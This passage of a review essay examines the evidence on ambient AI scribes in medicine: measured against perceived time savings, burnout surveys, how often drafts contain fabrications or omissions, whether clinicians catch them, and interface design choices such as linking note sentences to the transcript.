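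In a smaller study, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the typical time in notes fell by 0.5 minutes per appointment for clinicians with an AI scribe and by 0.2 minutes for those without one. The difference of 0.3 minutes comes to six minutes over 20 visits, similar to the Nabla result.

One of the most impressive burnout results comes from a study with no control group. Olson, Meeker and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians in six US health systems before and after 30 days of using Abridge's scribe (*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 2025). Among the 186 included in the burnout analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

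The effect would probably be smaller elsewhere. The clinicians had volunteered, and people are more likely to volunteer for help with paperwork when it is going especially badly. Some would have felt better a month later even without the software, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Researchers could measure this improvement in a control group of similar volunteers and subtract it.

Only 272 of the survey's 451 participants completed both questionnaires, and those who stopped using the scribe may have been less likely to fill in the second. If the missing clinicians had not improved, burnout would have fallen by roughly 8 percentage points instead of 13. Pilots at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare lost far more participants. Reynolds, writing for Medical Economics, reported that the pilots tracked more than 1,400 clinicians and that burnout at Mass General Brigham fell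 by 22 points. According to AusDoc's *AI scribes linked to reduced doctor burnout after just six weeks*, the survey results came from 265 doctors at Mass General Brigham and 62 at Emory.

The survey methods used by Olson and colleagues may also have encouraged favourable answers. The vendor sent out the surveys for five of the six health systems, the answers were not anonymous, and the follow-up questions began "With Abridge". Two independent researchers who received no money from the vendor analysed the data, which protects against bias in the analysis but can't correct for bias in the answers.

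Finally, the headline figure overstates how much a typical clinician changed. The researchers counted anyone who scored at least 3 out of 5 on a single question as burned out, so a clinician who moved from 3 to 2 no longer counted as burned out. On a 10-point scale, the average score fell only from 4.59 to 4.12.

Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarises a study of several hospitals and professions, published that September. The study found that a scribe reduced the burden of documentation. It too compared the same setting before and after the scribe was introduced, so changes in staffing, patients or the record system over those months could account for part of the improvement.

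In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, attending physicians at Stanford chose whether to use a scribe for each patient. When they used it, they spent 28% less time on documentation during the shift, but they tended to use it for less urgent cases. The tenth of users who used it most accounted for 70.5% of the patients seen with a scribe, so the result mostly describes a few physicians.

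The time saved also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. A pilot in another emergency department, included in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, compared AI scribes with human ones. Physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with the AI and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe, so the software can mean more work for a doctor who already has a human scribe.

### Time saved and time that feels saved

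Clinicians usually believe that a scribe saves them time, but their belief doesn't reliably show how much. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) followed physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who had chosen to use one. Of the 252 who answered a survey, 86.5% said it had reduced their documentation time. The researchers found no statistically significant association between these answers and each physician's activity in the record system.

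A physician whose documentation time had not changed had a 31% predicted chance of saying that the scribe had reduced it significantly. For a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a very large saving, the chance was 43%. Physicians who had saved a lot of time were therefore more likely to report a significant reduction, but many who had saved none also reported one.

The San Francisco physicians' average documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, but the study had no control group to show how much of this was due to the scribe. The researchers estimated that using the scribe for an extra 10% of visits saved half a minute per scheduled hour. The physicians used it in 59% of visits on average, so by this estimate the scribe would account for about three minutes of the roughly five-minute drop. Most of the benefit went to physicians who had been slow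 at documentation. Those who were already fast had less to gain, like the clinicians who gave up their scribes because they had good templates.

The gap between reported and measured savings was even wider in Hawaii. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians through a three-month pilot. Before the pilot, 25 of them said they spent at least eight hours a week on the record outside clinic hours, and during it only six said so. Yet the record system's logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, and their work outside normal hours fell by just 3.6 minutes a day, which could be due to chance. The survey included everyone and the logs only frequent users, but this should have made the measured savings look larger, since frequent users are the most likely to benefit.

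This may be partly because clinicians judge time by effort. Correcting a draft can take as long as writing a short note and still be easier, because the clinician no longer has to remember the conversation. Clinicians may also finish their notes sooner after a visit without spending much less time on them. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the typical delay before scribe users closed the record of a visit fell from 24.4 to 17.3 hours, while it rose slightly for non-users. A doctor with no unfinished notes at the end of the day could reasonably feel that the scribe had saved a lot of time.

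Some clinicians do not overestimate the time the software saves. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one clinician estimated that it saved 15 minutes a day, and another called it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

The difference between feeling less tired and saving time matters for a health system that pays for scribes by adding appointments. If a physician feels less tired but has gained only eight minutes, another 20-minute appointment would take more time than the scribe saved.

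### Less typing in a visit of the same length

A simulation in Toronto shows how documentation can shrink dramatically while the work takes about as long as before. In Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, nine primary care physicians each saw four simulated patients, two with a scribe and two without. The researchers filmed the physicians and timed what they did. Documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%, but the total length hardly changed:

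| Average seconds per encounter | Without scribe | With scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and handwriting | 329 | 100 |
| From end of conversation to finished note | 155 | 209 |
| Whole encounter | 923 | 861 |

With so few physicians, the 62-second difference in total length could easily be due to chance. The large fall in documentation time depends on how documentation was defined. The definition covered typing, writing by hand and pasting the draft into the record. It left out scrolling through the draft, reading it, and the roughly 29 seconds the software took to produce it, so much of the work that the scribe added did not count as documentation.

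Without a scribe, the physicians typed for an average of 194 seconds while they were with the patient. With one, they gave the patient more of their attention, with about 78 seconds more conversation without typing. They spent 54 seconds more on the note afterwards but still finished 62 seconds sooner overall.

The study design probably made the scribes look a little better than they were. Each physician saw one patient without a scribe and then a different patient of similar complexity with one, so they had already had some practice. But the scribes were separate from the record system, which will have added some time that an integrated product would save.

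Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, argues that clinicians who use medical AI of any kind exchange the work of producing text for the work of checking it. Whether this leaves them better off depends on how much they check, though they would save the most time by signing every draft unread.

### Pooled estimates

Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They found 21 studies of clinical AI that used established workload or burnout questionnaires, but could pool only two or three for any one effect of scribes:

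| Effect of AI scribes | Pooled estimate (95% confidence interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling rushed | −1.46 (−2.81 to −0.11) | 2 |
| Effort | −1.29 (−2.16 to −0.42) | 2 |
| Mental demand | −1.29 (−3.64 to +1.07) | 2 |
| Documentation time | −0.24 (−1.10 to +0.61) | 2 |
| Work exhaustion, in points | −0.35 (−0.58 to −0.12) | 3 |
| Burnout, odds ratio | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86) | 3 |

The first four rows are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores usually vary. The reductions in effort and in feeling rushed are very large by that measure, but the wide intervals make their true size uncertain. An odds ratio of 0.47 means that if half of a group had burnout beforehand, about 32% would have it afterwards.

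The researchers also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects a new clinic might see. For burnout, the interval runs from 0.06 to 3.82. In a clinic that starts with half its staff burned out, the share could end up between about 6% and 79%. Three studies are too few to predict the effect at a particular hospital. All three compared the same clinicians before and after they started using the software, and pooling the studies does not make up for their lack of control groups. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for workload and low for burnout.

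Their estimate for documentation time is less useful because they excluded studies that measured time without also using a workload or burnout questionnaire. A broader meta-analysis, cited in *Beyond Time Saved*, pooled 14 studies and found that documentation workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93). Results varied considerably between the studies, most of which were of low quality.

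### Is the relief real?

Clinicians report less strain more consistently than they save measurable time. Physicians found their work less demanding with both products at UCLA, exhaustion fell in Wisconsin, and in Hawaii the average rating for feeling rushed fell from 14.6 to 6.1 out of 20. Measured time savings ranged from almost nothing with DAX to 22 minutes a day in Wisconsin. The evidence for lower burnout is weaker than the evidence for lower workload. In Hawaii the burnout rate fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, but the change was not statistically significant in a group of 79.

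But ratings of strain are also more sensitive to expectations. Clinicians know whether they have a scribe, even in a randomised trial. Those who hoped the software would help may rate their work more favourably when they get it, while volunteers who were refused a scribe may be disappointed and rate theirs less favourably. Disappointment should have mattered less in the Wisconsin trial, where everyone knew they would eventually get a scribe, and exhaustion still fell there. Expectations could still have affected the results of both trials.

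Novelty is another possible explanation for the reduction in strain. In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, 40 clinicians rated their workload after one session with a scribe and one without. The UCLA trial lasted two months and the six-system study 30 days. The Wisconsin trial lasted 24 weeks, which makes pure novelty less likely, though the last group had the scribe for only part of that time. The measured time savings seem to last. Harvey and colleagues cite a one-year follow-up at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, in which scribe users saved 15,700 hours of documentation compared with non-users. There is no comparable evidence that the reduction in strain lasts as long.

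Attention is easier to check because other people can see it. In the six health systems, clinicians' rating of how fully they could attend to patients rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10, and Babylon's GPs had reported a similar improvement. Among patients of frequent users in Hawaii, the share who said their clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%. That difference could be chance, but the scores were already so high that the survey had little room to detect an improvement. The actors who tested Autoscribe in Toronto found physicians more present when they took no notes, and cameras in the later simulation recorded more conversation without typing. These observations don't depend on how the physicians felt about the software, so expectation alone is unlikely to explain the gain in attention.

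## How often are the drafts wrong, and do clinicians notice?

Clinicians who stop typing during the consultation have to rely on the draft afterwards, and drafts contain mistakes. Some are easy to spot on the page, but others are almost impossible to notice without remembering the conversation.

### Kinds of error

Fabrications range from a single word to a whole section of the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. In one of these calls, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had an examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible in the recording, and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

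A draft can omit information that belongs in the note. One draft recorded a prescription but no allergy status, although the clinician had asked about allergies and the patient had answered.

A misattribution assigns a fact to the wrong person or source. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists a draft that recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

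Errors of emphasis are harder to define because every statement in the draft may be true. A resident in Biro, Handley and colleagues' *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025) complained that a draft "harped on the steroid injections which doesn't matter". Underemphasizing something important is more dangerous. In one of the consultations Fox and colleagues used, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to get in touch urgently, but the draft put it with the instructions for booking a routine appointment.

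Some errors don't fit any of these descriptions well. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately changed the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two scribes recorded the withdrawn proposal as treatment given, one of them with the words "Thumb spica applied". A clinician who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and might wrongly conclude that the note was right. All the examples of this error came from one consultation, so its frequency is unknown. Fox and colleagues found a related error in drafts from all three products they tested, where plans were recorded as if they had already been carried out. One draft listed a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to book it.

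### An audit that found errors in one note in three

Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations in 2026 and collected 565 notes, because one product wrote two notes for each consultation. They used 57 mock consultations recorded at Babylon with actors, 45 simulated American visits and 40 conversations that the researchers wrote, so no real patients took part.

The researchers used language models to find the errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated the importance of each. The researchers dropped those rated low, which left 5,898. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if doing so was at all defensible. A third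 model settled disagreements.

Only 618 candidate mistakes remained, from 177 notes (31.3% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.0% to 35.6%). Several searches could find the same mistake, so the number of separate mistakes is smaller, about 265 by one way of grouping them.

The result depends heavily on the instructions. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, again under a more lenient rule, which was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable.

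| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the model roughly doubled the share of notes found to have an error, and changing the instruction more than tripled it, so the same notes can look mostly sound or almost all faulty.

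Clinicians' own standard seems closer to the lenient one. Sebastian Fox, a physician and the study's lead author, judged a mixture of surviving and rejected candidates without knowing which was which. Fox considered 20 of the 21 survivors and all nine rejected candidates genuine errors. In a separate sample, an independent clinician upheld all 12 survivors and all four rejected candidates. The reviewing models had rated all of these rejected candidates as important, so they are not typical of everything rejected. Still, the figure of one in three probably understates what a careful clinician would want to correct. The checks provide weaker evidence about false alarms, because two people who accepted 45 of 46 candidates may simply be inclined to agree with suggestions.

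The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. The company stands to benefit if buyers believe that scribes make many errors and that error rates mean little without good measurement. The study used none of Composo's products, and the researchers published their prompts and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts. But they did not name the scribes or release the notes, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

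The error rate also depended on which consultations were used. Errors remained in 43.4% of notes from the Babylon consultations and 28.3% of those from the American visits, but in less than a fifth of those from conversations the researchers wrote. The scribes also had no patient records, whereas an integrated product would usually have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

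### Why another study found errors in 70% of notes

Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's part aloud and a medical resident read the doctor's. The residents then checked the drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes (70%).

They had no strict panel to satisfy and could count anything they considered wrong, including irrelevant detail. They had also just read the script aloud, so they knew what the note should contain. The software was at least two years older than the products Fox and colleagues tested, but differences between reviewers could explain the gap on their own, since rates for the 2026 notes ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the reviewer. With only 44 notes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 82% because of chance alone, and the range should be wider because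 each script was used four times.

The studies differ even more on which errors are most common. Omissions made up 83% of the errors by one of Biro and colleagues' products and 54% of those by the other, but only 23% of the errors that survived review in the 2026 audit. The strict panel upheld 25% of suspected fabrications and 6% of suspected omissions. Reviewers can check a transcript to see whether the clinician mentioned a drug, but they have to judge whether a missing remark belonged in the note, and a reviewer who must reject anything debatable will reject most omissions. When the researchers rechecked 40 rejected omissions, they found that the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

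Taylor and colleagues studied notes of real visits in a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, where physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts. The physicians reported omissions in 18%, fabrications in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. About a third of the drafts had at least one fault, close to the main figure in the 2026 audit. The agreement is probably partly coincidence, because the physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They had no recording to compare with the draft and typically assessed it about four hours after the visit.

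Error rates sound much lower when they are given per sentence. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 50 doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in notes written by a language model. If these errors were spread randomly across sentences, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. NHS England expects organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but a buyer can't compare two suppliers' rates without knowing what each counted and who did the counting.

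### Clinicians disagree about what counts as an error

This problem predates today's scribes. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) asked five GPs to judge notes from the same 57 Babylon consultations that Fox and colleagues later used. Each GP listened to the recording, corrected five versions of the patient's history, and marked every incorrect statement and omission. Software had written four of the versions and the consulting clinician the fifth, but the GPs didn't know that a human had written one.

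The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lowest value usually considered acceptable is about 0.67. The GPs reached 0.54 on the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 on the number of omissions. Even when two GPs counted the same number of errors, they had often marked different words.

Some of the disagreement came from slips, as the task was long and tiring. Some came from differences in how GPs write notes. Some GPs record nearly everything and others only the essentials, so the same short note looked incomplete to one GP and fine to another. The GPs also marked several statements in one human-written note as incorrect because the consulting clinician had inferred conditions that the patient had not named. The clinician supervising the study found nothing wrong with that note.

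*Consultation Checklists* (2022) tested a possible remedy, in which a clinician lists the facts from the consultation and reviewers then check each note against the list. This gives all the reviewers the same starting point, but the clinician still has to decide what matters.

Reviewers still disagree about errors, even with better software. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether suspected errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a similar scale. A precise error rate for a scribe may therefore depend as much on the reviewers as on the software.

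### What drafts leave out of the patient's story

Auditors mostly look for facts that a clinician would want in the record, so they can overlook omissions that matter mainly to the patient, such as how an illness has affected their work or what they fear it might be.

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 papers on AI scribes and concluded that losing patients' stories is a real risk. According to the university's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, the software tends to put clinical information first, sometimes at the expense of how patients describe and experience their illness. It can also miss gestures, facial expressions and emotional state, which clinicians have to add themselves. Lucas Seuren, the review's first author, said in remarks carried by Epocrates that this loss could further disadvantage people whom health services already treat poorly.

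A patient's story can contain clinical information too. The omissions that physicians in Davis reported included a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, which they rated as potentially serious, and a discussion about safety at home and moving to assisted living.

The review also found that patients may hold back information about drug use, domestic abuse or mental health when they know software is processing the conversation. An audit that compares the note with the transcript can't detect this, because the information is missing from both.

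Research on the risks of AI scribes is thin compared with how widely Americans already use them, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The U.K. review that the article covers gathered findings and concerns from other studies and did not measure how much of a patient's account makes it into the notes. Clinicians writing their own notes also leave out much of what patients say. Researchers could test whether scribes leave out more by asking patients to read a scribe's note and a clinician's note from the same consultation and mark what is missing.

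### Do clinicians catch the errors?

An error in a draft does no damage if the clinician corrects it before signing. Regulators rely on this. In Great Britain, as Fox and colleagues explain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician is expected to review the summary. *From authoring to editing* argues that this safeguard works only if clinicians can spot the errors and actually review the drafts. It found that published evaluations of scribes had measured neither, because they concentrated on time and workload.

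Editing records give only a rough idea of whether physicians review the drafts. In Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. But some of the unchanged notes must have been correct, and a physician can rewrite half a draft for style and still overlook a wrong dose.

Clinicians' own reports have a similar weakness, because clinicians can't report errors they missed. The UCLA trial surveyed physicians about errors instead of auditing their notes, and they reported clinically significant inaccuracies occasionally. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 British GPs who used scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. Another 16% said they corrected no more than a tenth of what the scribe produced.

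#### A fabricated splint in Seoul

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, came closer to measuring whether clinicians notice errors. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they wrote notes for the same cases by editing drafts that a language model had produced from the patient's record, not from a recording.

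The researchers checked the 50 drafts and found six with omissions and one with a fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, but the least experienced one left it in.

One fabrication is far too few to estimate a detection rate. Even if the six physicians were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. They had also just written their own notes on the same cases, so they knew the details better than a doctor who finishes the day's notes in the evening would.

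Independent reviewers rated the physician-edited notes as more concise than the raw drafts but slightly less complete (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5) and slightly less correct (4.38 against 4.45). These small differences show that a doctor can remove good information along with the bad when editing.

#### Errors that are easy and hard to see

Human review catches some kinds of mistakes well. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and other fields, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors often look absurd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that speech recognition turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun".

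Language models produce more plausible errors. The same cardiologists found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about previous cancer treatment. They may have noticed it because a cardiologist would be unlikely to give that advice. An invented date or normal examination finding would not look out of place. Published examples like this one are also errors that someone noticed, so they make detection look easier than it is.

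Omissions are probably even harder to catch, because the clinician has to remember the conversation to notice them. Biro and colleagues point out that remembering it may be difficult after seeing several more patients.

In another 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, also cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes. An automated reviewer that the researchers had calibrated found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If every automated finding was a real and important error, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. That estimate is probably too high, because clinicians often disagree about whether such findings are errors at all. All the researchers worked for the company whose scribe they were testing.

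#### Drafted replies to patients

Health systems also use language models to draft doctors' replies to patients' written messages. The doctor can see the patient's question next to the draft, so checking the draft depends less on memory.

Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes an early test with GPT-4, in which radiation oncologists judged 58.3% of the drafted replies fit to send without editing. They thought that 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and that 0.6% could pose a risk of death. The usual fault was that the draft didn't urge the patient strongly enough to get help at once. A busy doctor could easily miss this error of emphasis in a polite and otherwise accurate reply.

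The doctors who made these judgements knew they were assessing replies, so the results show how many faults they found, not how many they would miss during a normal day. Errors that doctors catch can also take up their time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that used 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians to compare AI replies with those of real doctors.

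Researchers can measure the share of errors that clinicians miss by planting a known number in drafts and asking clinicians to review the drafts at their usual speed. Fox and colleagues call such a study the obvious next step for their own collection of notes. It would be most useful if the planted errors included omissions and plausible fabrications, and if the clinicians reviewed some notes straight after the consultation and others at the end of the day.

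### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

Notes written by hand contain errors too. GPs working for Moramarco and colleagues found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per human note. One clinician wrote that a patient's wife and children were all vomiting, when the patient had said only one child was. The generated notes were longer but worse, averaging 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. But the software was based on BART, the older kind of model that Babylon used.

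Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used language models to compare 53 of those human notes with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7. The strict panel that reduced the scribes' errors to 618 did not review the human notes, so this does not mean that clinicians make more errors than scribes. More than half of the discrepancies were facts missing from the notes, some of which the clinicians had no doubt left out on purpose.

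A fair comparison of AI and human notes needs the same reviewers and the same consultations for both, as in a study for the Veterans Health Administration. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 people produced notes on five standardised primary care cases, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who or what had written each one. The raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality, and UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) names thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as particular weaknesses.

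Scores of this kind are not very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two raters using the original version of the scale barely agreed. But random disagreement tends to hide differences between two groups of notes, and is unlikely to produce a difference that favours the notes written by people on every aspect. The number of cases is a greater concern, since five can't represent the variety of primary care.

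Other comparisons are more favourable to the software. The emergency department pilot that timed physicians with AI and human scribes also compared note quality across 710 visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that quality was similar for adults but lower with the AI for children. In Seoul, reviewers rated the model's drafts as more complete and more correct than the notes physicians wrote themselves. When a draft left something out, 58% of the physicians' notes on that case also left it out. Those drafts had an advantage, though, because the model could draw on what doctors had already written in the record.

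The results suggest that an unedited draft from a scribe is usually somewhat worse than a note a clinician has written with care. But many everyday notes are not written with care. In the intensive care notes that Grattan and colleagues examined, 86% contained an error in the copied text. For patients, the more important comparison is between the notes clinicians sign with a scribe and those they sign without one. Only the Seoul study compared these, and the edited drafts scored higher for correctness than the notes written without a scribe (4.38 against 4.20).

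### What is known about harm

Physicians in Davis judged that 19 of their 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The pilot produced 7,545 drafts in two months, so at the same rate about 400 of them would have had an error this serious. Taylor and colleagues rated the drafts, not the signed notes, so physicians may have corrected nearly all of these errors before signing.

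Reports of harm are rare. In the UCLA trial, physicians given a scribe used it in about a third of their 48,349 visits, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. This offers some reassurance about immediate, obvious injuries, but the trial lasted only two months, and an event would be recorded only if someone noticed it and connected it with the note. An allergy missing from the record may do no harm until another doctor prescribes the drug years later, and by then it may not occur to anyone that the scribe left it out.

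Errors in notes can also cause non-medical harm. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes a patient whose medical leave claim ran into difficulties because of errors in an AI-generated note. Other clinicians had copied these into their own notes, which made the errors look better established than they were. This is a single account from the patient's side, so it can't show how often such problems occur.

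Software can spread an error in the same way. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added AI-generated text to hospital records that predate language models. Some of the text cautiously suggested diagnoses that the records did not support. When other language models summarised the records, their summaries included the unsupported diagnoses, and standard automatic quality measures did not detect them. Because the text was added for the experiment, the results can't show how often this happens in real hospitals, but they do show how a "possible" diagnosis that one doctor failed to delete could reach another who never reads the original note.

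## Which design choices help a clinician check and control the draft?

A clinician with a few minutes between patients can check a draft properly only if the software makes checking quick. Developers decide when the draft appears, how much of the note it covers, whether its statements link back to the conversation, and how long it is. Researchers have compared links, omission warnings and ways of correcting text with alternatives, but not in real consultations. The other choices are based mostly on what clinicians said they preferred or what developers thought was safe.

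### Writing during the call

Babylon's first model was trained on whole conversations paired with whole notes. To write during the call, the model needed examples of unfinished conversations paired with unfinished notes, which nobody had written. Knoll and colleagues made them from existing transcripts and notes. They used a similarity function to match each sentence of a note to sentences in the transcript, then used the matches to pair successive chunks of the conversation with the corresponding parts of the note.

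Matching the note to the transcript is hard because one sentence in the note can draw on several parts of the conversation. In the hearing-loss consultation, the clinician's first sentence covers the six weeks of poor hearing, the ringing and the dizziness. The patient mentioned the ringing and dizziness only after describing an episode from a year earlier, which comes second in the note. If the software pairs that first sentence with the opening minute of the call, the model could learn to write about ringing before anyone has mentioned it. Knoll and colleagues don't explain how they handled such sentences, which are probably common. *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a collection of conversations and notes for testing software, reports that in two sets of consultations, between 67% and 75% of the links between note and transcript crossed, meaning that the note and the conversation put things in a different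 order.

Because the retrained model only added text, GPs could trust the lines they had already checked. But patients correct themselves, and an add-only note can't. Here is an invented example:

| Patient's words | Line added to the note |
|---|---|
| "My ear's been hurting for three days" | L ear pain 3 days. |
| "No, no allergies" | No drug allergies. |
| "Actually, penicillin gave me a rash once" | Rash with penicillin. |

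The finished note contains both "No drug allergies" and "Rash with penicillin". The GP has to notice the contradiction and delete the first line, which was a correct record when they checked it. Software that rewrote the whole note would probably keep only the penicillin allergy, but it might also change the line about the ear, so the GP would have to reread everything after each update. As a compromise, the software could propose a change to an earlier line and wait for the clinician to accept it, much as one Australian GP wanted. Knoll and colleagues did not test add-only notes against either alternative.

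Most of the scribes in recent studies avoid the problem by showing the draft after the consultation. Vaid and colleagues describe Alberta's scribe as working this way, and Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes scribes in general as producing drafts for review after an appointment. *Beyond human ears* distinguishes products that process audio in real time from those that process a finished recording, but real-time software can also wait until the end of the consultation to show the draft.

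So current products mostly follow the design that made Babylon's GPs uneasy, though the wait is now short. *For the record* reports a wait of about a minute for a 15-minute consultation, and the scribe in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* took about ten seconds. With a ten-second wait, a clinician could read the draft and ask about anything missing before the patient leaves. This would provide much of the benefit of a live note without the distraction, but only if clinicians read the draft then.

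### Leaving out the diagnosis and plan

Babylon kept diagnoses and treatment advice out of its drafts because Knoll and colleagues worried that a wrong draft could mislead clinicians or influence their decisions. In the hearing-loss case, the draft could have included the tinnitus and dizziness, but not the suspected earwax or the appointment five days later to examine the ear.

Current scribes usually draft the diagnosis and plan too. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports that Abridge's scribe also uses earlier notes, existing diagnoses and the diagnosis for the current visit, so it has more information than Babylon's model did.

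Jinoos Yazdany, who heads rheumatology at San Francisco General Hospital, showed what a drafted plan can leave out in an April 2026 workshop talk, published with John Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. Yazdany's own plan for a patient with lupus explained why reducing steroids came first, what was odd about a facial swelling, and what to do if a higher dose of another drug upset the patient's stomach. A scribe's plan listed only drugs, doses and a referral. Yazdany picked both examples, and they may describe different visits, so they illustrate the concern but don't measure it. A more alarming draft contained "Continue tacrolimus" after doctor and patient had decided to stop the drug because of serious side effects.

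Yazdany does not use the drafted assessment and plan, because writing it is part of thinking the case through. Two of Babylon's first seven clinicians would probably agree. Other doctors may be happy to correct a drafted plan. A product can serve both groups by letting them insert each section separately, as the one at Irvine did. We still don't know whether a drafted plan changes what doctors decide, because none of these studies gave clinicians the same scribe with and without a drafted plan.

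### Links to the conversation

Babylon's GPs rejected a running transcript because there was too much to read. A link from a statement in the note to the transcript shows only the passage behind that statement. According to Abridge's help page *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, when the clinician highlights text in the note, the editor highlights the matching part of the transcript. A double click plays the recording.

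The links stop working once the recording and transcript are deleted. The health system that Aslim and colleagues studied kept both for 30 days, and slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2025) describe a deployment that also deleted them. Early deletion protects patients' privacy and would reassure the GPs who feared being sued over a forgotten remark. But a clinician who learns three months after the visit that a line is disputed can't check it against the recording or transcript.

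*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes one way to link summary sentences to their sources. The software summarises long patient records rather than single visits. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The software calculates the cosine of the angle between a summary sentence's vector and that of every sentence in the source note, where 1 means the same direction. It links the summary sentence to the source sentence with the highest cosine and labels the match "verified" if the cosine is at least 0.70.

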